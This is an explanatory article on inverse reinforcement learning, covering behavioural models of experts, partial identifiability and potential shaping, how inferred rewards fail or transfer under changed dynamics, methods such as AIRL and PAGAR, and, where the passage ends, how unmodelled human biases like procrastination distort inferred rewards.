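# Acting on inferred rewards: how errors in inverse reinforcement learning change behaviour, spread through populations and can be detected

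## Learning a reward from an expert and acting on it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An IRL method takes records of an expert's behaviour, such as a person driving a car, and produces a reward function. This function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes that suit the expert better. A second program, the learner, can then train to collect as much of that reward as possible. Engineers use IRL to teach machines tasks that people can do but struggle to describe, and biologists have used it to study animals.

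The inferred reward function usually differs from the one the expert is pursuing. In some settings the learner still performs about as well as the expert, but in others it performs much worse.

One reason to use IRL is that reward functions are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and the nuisance of changing lanes too often. A reward function must give each of these a weight, and Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could choose the weights even though they both knew how to drive. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a task as simple as putting a peg in a hole,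 guided by camera images, needs a non-trivial reward function. Demonstrations are often easier to obtain. For example, a carmaker can collect them from its customers.

### Decision problems, policies and returns

IRL methods usually describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

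A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. When an agent follows a policy, it collects a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

$$R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives one step late adds 9 to the return. Since chance affects both the actions and the states, the return of a policy, written $J(\pi)$, is an average over the possible sequences of states and actions. An optimal policy has the highest return available. The regret of any other policy is the difference between that return and its own, $\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)$. When regret is used to judge a learner, it has to be calculated with the true reward, normally the one the expert is pursuing, even if the learner trained on a different one.

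The quantity $Q^\star(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally.

### Two steps instead of copying

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL starts with a policy, or a sample of what the policy does, and infers a reward function. To build an agent with IRL, developers first infer a reward from demonstrations, then use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise it.

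An alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the expert's actions, by training a model on pairs of situations and expert responses. Abbeel and Ng argued for inferring the reward, on the grounds that reinforcement learning as a field is based on the assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A driver who repeats yesterday's steering movements is likely to crash because the other cars are in different places today, but the reasons for those movements still apply.

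Abbeel and Ng tested the idea on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could step in four directions, but three times in ten the step failed and the agent moved at random. The grid was divided into 64 square blocks, each with a one-in-ten chance of carrying a positive reward. One learner copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen one and moved at random elsewhere. The IRL learner came close to the expert's return after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying learner needed. It needed fewer still when told which blocks carried a reward.

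The comparison somewhat favoured the IRL learner, which had the exact transition probabilities and a solver that computed optimal policies, while the mimic had only the demonstrations. So the experiment supports the narrower claim that learning a reward function is efficient when the learner can already predict the effects of its actions.

People also use IRL to study someone's preferences rather than to imitate them. Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish these two uses in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An inferred reward that misdescribes the expert's aims is fine for imitation as long as it helps the learner behave well, but it fails to show what the person wants even if the behaviour looks perfect.

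### Three models of the expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the expert's policy depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model, and most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

In the simplest model, the expert is optimal and takes only actions with the highest $Q^\star(s,a)$ in every state. A single suboptimal action by the expert contradicts this model.

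The Boltzmann-rational model allows for slips. The expert may take any action, but takes better ones more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^\star(s,b))}$$

The sum runs over all available actions $b$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how reliable the expert is. Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$ the expert picks the better one about 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time.

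Maximum causal entropy (MCE) is the third model. Here the expert maximises the return plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

$H(\pi(s_t))$ is the entropy of the expert's choice in state $s_t$, a measure of how evenly the expert spreads probability over the actions, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The policy that maximises this sum has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, but with a "soft" value in place of $Q^\star$:

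$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha \log \sum_{b} \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',b)/\alpha\big)\right]$$

A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses noisily now but values each action as if all its later choices would be optimal, whereas an MCE expert takes the randomness of its later choices into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may sensibly take the direct train, even though someone who never missed one would take the faster route. The entropy bonus roughly captures this caution.

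*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) brought entropy into IRL. A later refinement, maximum causal entropy (MCE), counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices, given what the expert knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that also counting the randomness of the surroundings would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. They add that MCE is popular because no demonstration is impossible under it, so a method can learn from people who make mistakes.

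All three models still describe someone who is optimal apart from noise. Real people deviate from this in measurable ways, and some modelling errors distort the inferred reward far more than others.

### Many rewards behind one behaviour

The reward may be impossible to identify even with an exactly correct behavioural model and unlimited demonstrations. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any optimal expert. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set always contains the zero reward, along with many others. The problem is called partial identifiability, meaning that several rewards fit the same behaviour and even perfect data cannot distinguish between them.

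The best-known source of such alternatives is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. Then change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For an example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and give a traveller two ways home. The direct road pays 1 on arrival. The other road passes an inn, and pays 0 on reaching the inn and 2 on getting home. Now set the potential to 10 at the inn and 0 everywhere else. The road past the inn compares as follows:

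- original reward: $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$
- shaped reward: $9 + 0.9 \times (-8) = 1.8$

The direct road gives a reward of 1 under both reward functions, so the traveller goes past the inn in both cases. But anyone who read the shaped reward as a description of motives would conclude that the traveller likes inns and dislikes going home.

The cancellation holds in general because the amount the potential adds when the agent enters a state is subtracted, with discounting, when it leaves. This leaves a shift of $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state but not on what the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities. Conversely, they proved that no other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, is guaranteed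 to preserve the optimal policies without more knowledge of the MDP. They also traced some well-known bugs in hand-tuned rewards to additions that were not potential shaping.

The remaining ambiguity depends on the behavioural model, and noisy experts reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same (for example, replacing a reward of 2 or 0 on a coin toss with a certain reward of 1). Neither change affects how the reward ranks any two policies in that environment. An optimal expert reveals less, because choosing the best action does not show how much worse the others were. Two rewards can therefore have the same optimal policies but differ widely on all the others.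 If the expert habitually picks one of several equally good actions, the data may not determine even the set of optimal policies.

Ambiguity in a learned reward does harm only when it changes the result someone needs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this formally. Let $f$ be the process that turns a reward into data and $g$ the calculation someone wants to do with the learned reward, such as finding an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. For the three standard models, and an optimal expert who shows every optimal action, the ambiguity is harmless for computing an optimal policy, provided that the behavioural model is correct and the learner acts in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

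### Where a wrong reward comes from

Ambiguity is one cause of wrong rewards, and more demonstrations of the same kind do not resolve it. Asking the expert to compare options directly can help, but it gives the expert more work.

A separate problem arises when the method uses the wrong model of how the expert chooses. If someone keeps missing the fast train through oversleeping, a method that assumes optimal choices infers that they prefer the slow one. In the notation of Skalse and Abate, the expert produces behaviour $g(R^\star)$ from the true reward $R^\star$, while the method assumes some other rule $f$ and returns a reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R) = g(R^\star)$. This $\hat R$ fits the behaviour exactly but can still be wrong.

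Limited data is another problem, because a few demonstrations give only an estimate of the expert's policy and leave out the states the expert never entered. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the rewards consistent with a set of demonstrations lead to different optimal policies, though these policies may differ only in the unvisited states.

Finally, the method may search a class of reward functions that does not contain the true one. If the expert cares about passengers' comfort but every reward function in the class depends only on lanes and collisions, the method cannot learn that comfort matters.

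Researchers use "misspecification" for two things that are easy to confuse. It can mean a wrong assumption in the method, most often a wrong behavioural model, or it can mean a wrong inferred reward, as in "misspecified reward function". A method with a wrong assumption sometimes still infers a usable reward, and ambiguity or lack of data can lead to a wrong reward even when all the assumptions are correct.

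### Why a wrong reward can still give the right return

Abbeel and Ng found conditions under which errors in the inferred reward do not matter. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state, $R^\star(s) = w^\star \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w^\star$. In the driving case, the features might include whether the car has just hit something and which lane it is in. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

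For any policy, let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of expected discounted feature totals, that is, how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the true return is just $J(\pi) = w^\star \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now suppose that the learner's policy $\tilde\pi$ has totals within a distance $\epsilon$ of the totals of the expert's policy $\pi_E$. Then

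$$|J(\pi_E) - J(\tilde\pi)| = |w^\star \cdot (\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\tilde\pi))| \le \|w^\star\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\tilde\pi)\|_2 \le 1 \cdot \epsilon.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, and the second uses the limits on the weights and on the distance. The proof does not use the inferred weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the same argument as the reason for matching features instead of trying to recover the true weights.

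A learner can infer the wrong weights and still earn the expert's return. For example, an expert might weight two features at 0.5 each and choose between two roads. Road A has feature totals of (8, 8) and road B has (6, 9), so the expert prefers A, with a true return of 8 against 7.5. A learner that infers weights of (1, 0) misses half of what the expert cares about, but it scores A at 8 and B at 6, so it also takes A and earns the same return.

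The proof does not use a behavioural model either. Abbeel and Ng describe the expert as trying to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding", and the bound holds however badly the expert does. It guarantees only that the learner's regret is at most the expert's regret plus $\epsilon$, and a learner that matches a poor expert has a poor policy.

Policies that behave differently can earn equal returns. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, several policies can produce the same totals. For example, two drivers can spend the same discounted time in each lane but change lanes in different places. MCE methods choose, from all policies with the expert's totals, the one with the highest causal entropy. The reward weights are the penalties that enforce the match with the expert's totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games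 with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same rule to very large populations of agents.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches the match in rounds, starting from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when no allowed weights leave the expert ahead by more than $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng proved that it always stops, in a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. At least one policy in the collection then comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert on the true reward, but the algorithm does not identify which one. Either a person inspects the candidates, or the learner picks one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average totals match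 the expert's. The policy with the guarantee may therefore be a mixture that maximises none of the inferred rewards.

They also tried the method in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Judging by eye, the learner picked up every style. In one style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, which on that road meant driving into them. Indifference to collisions would mean a weight of zero, but the reward behind the selected policy gave them a weight of 0.0094, so it slightly rewarded each crash. The weight for being in the middle lane was 0.8126. The learner still stayed in the middle lane all the time, as the demonstrator had, and its collision figure was 0.054 against the demonstrator's 0.060. The evidence is loose, because nobody had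 specified a true reward for measuring returns and a person chose among the learned policies by inspection. But it is a clear example of a learned reward that misstates the demonstrator's motive and still produces roughly the right behaviour.

The guarantee rests on several conditions, and it can fail when any of them does.

**The environment stays the same.** The totals $\mu(\pi)$ depend on the transition probabilities, the starting states and the discount rate. If a third road opens with totals (9, 1), the learner with weights (1, 0) will take it and get a true return of 5, while the expert would still get 8. The bound is also an average over starting states, so a learner can match the expert overall but do worse from particular states. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* avoids this by requiring a match from every starting state.

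The method assumes that the features cover what matters. If the true reward includes a part that the features miss, and the size of that part never exceeds $e$ in any state, the added loss is at most proportional to $e$. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful, but the constant can be large. The missing part can add up over the whole run for both expert and learner, so the worst-case added loss is $2e/(1-\gamma)$, or $200e$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Adding features reduces this risk but raises the number of demonstrations needed.

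*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) identifies a hidden assumption that the features have the right scale. If somebody records collisions in a unit a thousand times too large, the recorded numbers will be a thousand times smaller and the true weight on them must be a thousand times larger, so a tiny mismatch in the totals can hide a large loss.

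The guarantee requires the learner's feature totals to match the expert's, but the learner has only an estimate of the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng proved that $m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. With 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, 95% confidence and an allowed loss of 5 on a scale where the largest possible return is 100, this is about 400,000 demonstrations. Their grid experiment had the same number of features and the same discount rate but needed only a few demonstrations, so the formula is very pessimistic, at least for problems like that one. A more serious problem is that finding a reward that fits the expert's behaviour and then maximising it does not by itself make the totals match. For example, the all-zero reward fits every optimal expert, but every policy maximises it,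 including policies whose totals are far from the expert's.

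## A learned reward used in changed surroundings

Developers often want to use a learned reward somewhere new. A carmaker might collect demonstrations in one city and train cars for another. Abbeel and Ng argued for inferring rewards on the grounds that a driver's reasons still apply when the traffic changes. But an inferred reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly in one environment can fail completely after a small change to that environment.

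### A blocked corridor

An expert stands at a junction with two one-way corridors that lead to the same goal. The goal is two steps away on the left and four on the right. Reaching it is worth 1 and ends the task, and the discount rate is 0.9. Going left therefore has a return of 0.9 and going right has a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the expert goes left.

Suppose that an IRL method outputs the expert's advantage function,

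$$A^\star(s,a) = Q^\star(s,a) - \max_b Q^\star(s,b),$$

which measures how much the expert would lose by taking action $a$ instead of the best one. At the junction it gives 0 for left and $0.729 - 0.9 = -0.171$ for right. Inside the corridors there is only one move, so it gives 0. A learner that maximises this reward goes left, just like the expert.

If the left corridor is now blocked, going left leaves the agent at the junction. The inferred reward still gives 0 for left and −0.171 for right. A new learner trained on it will keep going left forever, because that incurs no penalty. Its true return is 0, although 0.729 was available.

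The inferred reward is the true reward plus potential shaping, where the potential of each state is the best return available from it. This is 0.9 at the junction, 1 in the left corridor and 0.81 in the first cell of the right corridor. The shaped rewards at the junction are:

- left: $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$
- right: $0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.171$

Shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, but the shaping term depends on where an action leads. Once the corridor is blocked, left leads back to the junction, so the correct shaped reward for it is $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.09$. Pushing left forever would give a total of $-0.9$, against $-0.171$ for going right, so the learner would go right. But the inferred reward was a shaped version of the true reward only under the old dynamics. It stores one number for each state and action, which reflects where the action used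 to lead, so it still gives left a reward of 0.

A reward function that also depends on the next state could in principle give −0.09 here. But the expert never pushed against a wall, so the method has no data to learn that value from.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Some IRL methods really do output the advantage function. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for the simplest version of their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL). AIRL trains two programs against each other: a discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, while the learner tries to fool it. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert is

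$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $f$ is the function that the discriminator adjusts. Training settles when the learner acts exactly like the expert and the discriminator can only guess, so that $D = 1/2$ everywhere. Then $\exp f(s,a)$ equals the expert's probability of taking action $a$. For an MCE expert, the logarithm of that probability is the advantage function in its "soft" form, up to the weight of the entropy bonus.

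As a remedy, Fu and colleagues proposed letting the reward depend only on the state. They write $f$ as $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, so that $h$ can absorb any shaping, and keep only $g$ as the learned reward. They proved that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour in one environment gives the right policy under all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and the original dynamics meet a condition.

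The proof starts from two state-only rewards that explain the same expert's behaviour. Their difference must be a shaping term, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$. Neither reward depends on the action, so this term cannot either. Fu and colleagues conclude that all states that can follow $s$ must have the same potential $\Phi$. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of links connect every pair of states, the potential is the same everywhere, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

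The corridors do not meet this condition, and a state-only reward can fail there. One such reward adds 0.9 to the true reward for each step that starts at the junction and subtracts 1 for each step that starts in the first cell of either corridor. The changes cancel on both routes, since $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, so this reward explains the expert's behaviour as well as the true one does. With the left corridor blocked, however, a learner using it never leaves the junction, because it collects 0.9 for every step there, or 9 in total after discounting. The condition would hold if the agent could wait in any cell. The expert's choice not to wait at the junction would then rule this reward out.

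Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward is safe under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. This is too strong, because by the 1999 theorem on shaping, a state-only reward remains safe after adding the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, computed from the actual next state.

In experiments on random problems with 16 states, learning a reward that depended only on the state recovered the true reward and gave an optimal policy under new transition probabilities. Learning a reward that could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage function, and the resulting policy did only slightly better than acting at random under the new transitions.

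A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The demonstrations showed it running on four legs, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled the two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl forwards on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, against 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. The experimenters also tested a policy from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a related method that copies the expert without producing a usable reward. That policy was nearly optimal on four legs but scored −58.8 with the front legs disabled.

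The restriction can lower performance when the surroundings stay the same. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 891.9 with the original dynamics, and the unrestricted version scored 1839.8. A state-only reward cannot penalise an action itself, for example for using fuel.

### Experts in more than one environment

Watching experts with the same aims in different environments can also narrow down the reward. An expert in the blocked maze goes right, which the advantage reward from the first maze cannot explain.

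A single MCE expert leaves a lot open. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state, and the reward

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal. There are as many free numbers as there are states. A second expert with the same reward gives a second formula, with its own transition probabilities and its own $v$, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With $|S|$ states, this is a set of linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns.

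Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when $2|S| - 1$ of these equations are independent. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes nobody's behaviour. In each of 100 random problems with 18 states, they found the required 35 independent equations. Two experts in the same environment are sometimes enough if they discount the future at different rates.

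In some environments, no number of experts is enough to identify the whole reward. Many problems include a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather or the demand for a product. A reward that depends only on the weather has no effect on behaviour, because no action changes the weather, so demonstrations cannot reveal it. Failing to learn it does no harm in a new environment, as long as the agent cannot affect the weather there either.

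So Rolland and colleagues looked for a weaker condition under which the learner would still act optimally in a new environment. They proved that every reward consistent with two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this on a grid with 400 states in which wind pushes the agent. Observing four experts under different wind patterns was not enough to identify the reward, but the recovered reward still gave the optimal policy under a new pattern.

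They found the same in a model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies at random. The model gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed, but the learned reward still carried over to a firm with much larger productivity shocks. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, they could recover it exactly.

These results assume that the learner knows each expert's policy perfectly. With a finite set of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the condition and the learner can still find out almost nothing about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, where the experts prefer the second. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in the other a single action has a very slight effect,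 which is enough to satisfy the condition. But both experts act almost at random, so the true reward with its sign reversed explains their behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions matter, a learner with the reversed reward avoids the state that the experts preferred.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of degree. They call a reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if its optimal policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the true return in each of them. In any environment, some changes to the reward can't be detected from an expert's behaviour. They measure how different two environments are by the angle between their sets of undetectable changes. When the angle is small, a little noise in the data is enough to obscure the difference. They prove that a reward learned from experts in two sufficiently different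 environments transfers to any dynamics, provided the estimates are accurate enough. With one expert, their guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics.

These methods all infer a reward and then plan with it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes taking the new environment into account while learning from the old one. The learner's error comes from both the estimated reward and the new environment's transitions, and a method that infers the reward first deals with these two sources separately.

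### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Expert time is often expensive, but the environment can be easy to change, as with road conditions in a driving simulator. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that chooses which environment the expert should demonstrate in next.

The method estimates how much the best policy in each environment would change if part of the reward changed slightly. If the policy would change a lot, demonstrations in that environment reveal that part of the reward. If it would not change at all, as with potential shaping or rewards in states the agent cannot reach, the demonstrations reveal nothing about that part. The learner first tries each available environment. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most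 new information.

Villin and colleagues proved a bound on the true return that the learner loses in a new environment. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, and up to constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm} + g_\perp B_\theta^2.$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can together reveal, $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects noise in the demonstrations, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the reward weights. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. The second term does not shrink, and it contains $g_\perp$, which measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. For the available environments, $g_\perp$ is zero.

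The bound assumes an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of noise. Villin and colleagues extend it to a misspecified expert, whose behaviour in every available environment is optimal for a reward close to the true one. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ be this expert's largest loss of true return in any of those environments. The learner's bound then grows by a term proportional to $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, which remains however many demonstrations the learner sees.

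This covers people who are slightly mistaken about the task. It also covers people who are more or less erratic than the method assumes, in which case $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ grows at most with the square of the relative error in the assumed noise parameter. It does not cover an expert whose mistakes fit no single nearby reward, such as someone who plans only a step or two ahead.

The experiments used random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from either a set of 10 environments or just one of them. Villin and colleagues then measured the learner's largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The environments differed from one another about equally in some sets and unevenly in others.

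| How the learner was trained | Largest loss × 100, even differences | Largest loss × 100, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active choice after trying each in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the differences were even, almost all the benefit came from using several environments, and which ones were used hardly mattered. The choice mattered more when the differences were uneven. In both cases, IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. This counts against the idea that a reward automatically transfers better than a policy.

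In a second experiment, with sets of 100 random mazes, the method surprisingly often asked the expert to demonstrate in mazes where walls cut off every goal. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary cells are all worth the same. In the corridor example, this would rule out a reward for standing at the junction. Actively choosing mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as trying each maze in turn did with 100. All these problems were small enough to solve exactly, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work.

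### Training against many rewards at once

Zhou and Li (2023) instead collect a set of rewards that all explain the expert reasonably well, and train one policy to do well under every one of them. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (*PAGAR*), does not require finding the right reward.

A reward $r$ enters the set if the expert's return under $r$, minus the best return any policy achieves under $r$, is at least a chosen threshold $\delta$. Some versions add an entropy bonus to the policy's return. The policy then minimises its worst regret over the set $\mathcal{R}$:

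$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[ \max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi) \right]$$

$J_r$ is the return under $r$. In practice, three programs take turns. The "protagonist" is the policy that developers will eventually use. A search program looks for a reward in the set under which the protagonist does badly, and the "antagonist" trains on that reward to show how much better a policy could do.

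In the blocked maze, suppose the set contains only the true reward and the advantage function. Let the learner go right with probability $p$ and otherwise push left forever. Its regret is $0.729(1-p)$ under the true reward and $0.171p$ under the advantage function. The maximum of the two regrets is lowest at $p = 0.81$, where both are about 0.14. The true return is then $0.81 \times 0.729 \approx 0.59$, which is below the best possible return of 0.729 but far above the 0 earned by always pushing left.

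The answer depends on the scale of the rewards. The advantage function multiplied by 10 fits the expert's behaviour just as well as the original, but replacing the original with it in the candidate set lowers $p$ to about 0.30 and the true return to about 0.22. A developer therefore has to limit the size of the candidate rewards, and the choice of limit affects the result.

Zhou and Li also give an example in which a single reward fails without any change of environment. The task is to visit two states within five steps, each with a probability of at least one half. To succeed, a policy must take a certain action at the start between 50% and about 70% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL put all the weight on one of the states, so the resulting policy took that action every time and reached the other state less than a quarter of the time. The PAGAR policy succeeded for every threshold below 1.1,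 on a scale where the best-fitting reward scored about 2.8.

In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) recast inverse reinforcement learning in terms of "task alignment". They define a task by a set of acceptable policies and a partial ranking of policies that puts the acceptable ones above the rest. A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. A task-aligned reward does not have to be the expert's true reward.

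Suppose there are 50 acceptable policies. By this definition, a task-aligned reward ranks them in the top 50 places, so any policy with fewer than 50 policies at or above its level, counting itself, must be acceptable. If at least one candidate reward is aligned, a policy that ranks this high under all the candidates is acceptable, even though the learner has not identified which candidate is aligned.

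For the transfer test, Zhou and Li collected 10 demonstrations in a grid world where the agent sees only a small area in front of it and has to find an opening in a wall and reach a target. They then trained learners in three different layouts, where the learners could practise but received no new demonstrations. PAGAR outperformed GAIL and two other imitation methods in all three. This is a fairly easy comparison to win, since GAIL had already transferred badly in the ant experiment.

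The gains were smaller when the dynamics stayed the same. In a test on four simulated robots, where the learner learned only from recorded data, adding PAGAR to the existing method RECOIL raised the average score from 80.84 to 92.94 on HalfCheetah, from 106.87 to 111.16 on a one-legged hopper, and from 113.34 to 121 on an ant robot. The walking robot's score stayed at 108.40.

PAGAR's guarantees depend on two main assumptions. First, the candidate set must contain at least one task-aligned reward, and under the aligned rewards there must be a wide enough gap between good and bad policies. Zhou and Li expect this to hold most easily for tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Second, some policy must have low regret under every reward in the set. They consider this reasonable because the expert's own policy should qualify. That argument works in the environment where the expert gave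 the demonstrations, but it can fail in a new one, such as the blocked maze, where the expert's old policy is still to go left.

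## An expert whose biases the learner does not model

Most guarantees for a learned reward assume an expert who is optimal apart from some noise. But people also make systematic errors, such as putting off dull tasks, overrating their control over chance events and forgetting their passwords. If the behavioural model does not include such errors, an IRL method has to attribute them to what the person wants.

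### Good predictions from a wrong model of the person

Steinhardt and Evans described this problem in a 2017 blog post. An IRL method adjusts its estimate of the reward until the estimate predicts the actions in the data. Nobody observes the true reward, so nothing in the process corrects a wrong estimate that still predicts those actions.

A method can infer the wrong preferences if it is wrong about what the person knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. A method can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. If it wrongly assumes that someone could have done something, it may infer that they strongly preferred not to. With video data, it is also unclear what counts as an action. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may reveal nothing about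 the pilot's values, but a standard program for labelling actions in video would probably still count it as an action.

Their fullest example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of −1, or wait, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer get the reward. The method is given the utility of working and must infer $R$, which is how much Alice cares about the paper.

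A fully rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or never, because waiting only lowers the reward. The real Alice waits for eight days and writes it on the ninth. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience, can explain this. Suppose that a gain or loss $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its size, that $R$ is 4, and that the reward arrives two days after the work. Ignoring the tiny cost of delay, Alice compares

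- working today: $-1 + 4/3 \approx 0.33$
- working tomorrow: $-1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5$

Until the ninth day, she puts off the work because doing it tomorrow looks better. On the ninth day the choice is between 0.33 and nothing, so she works.

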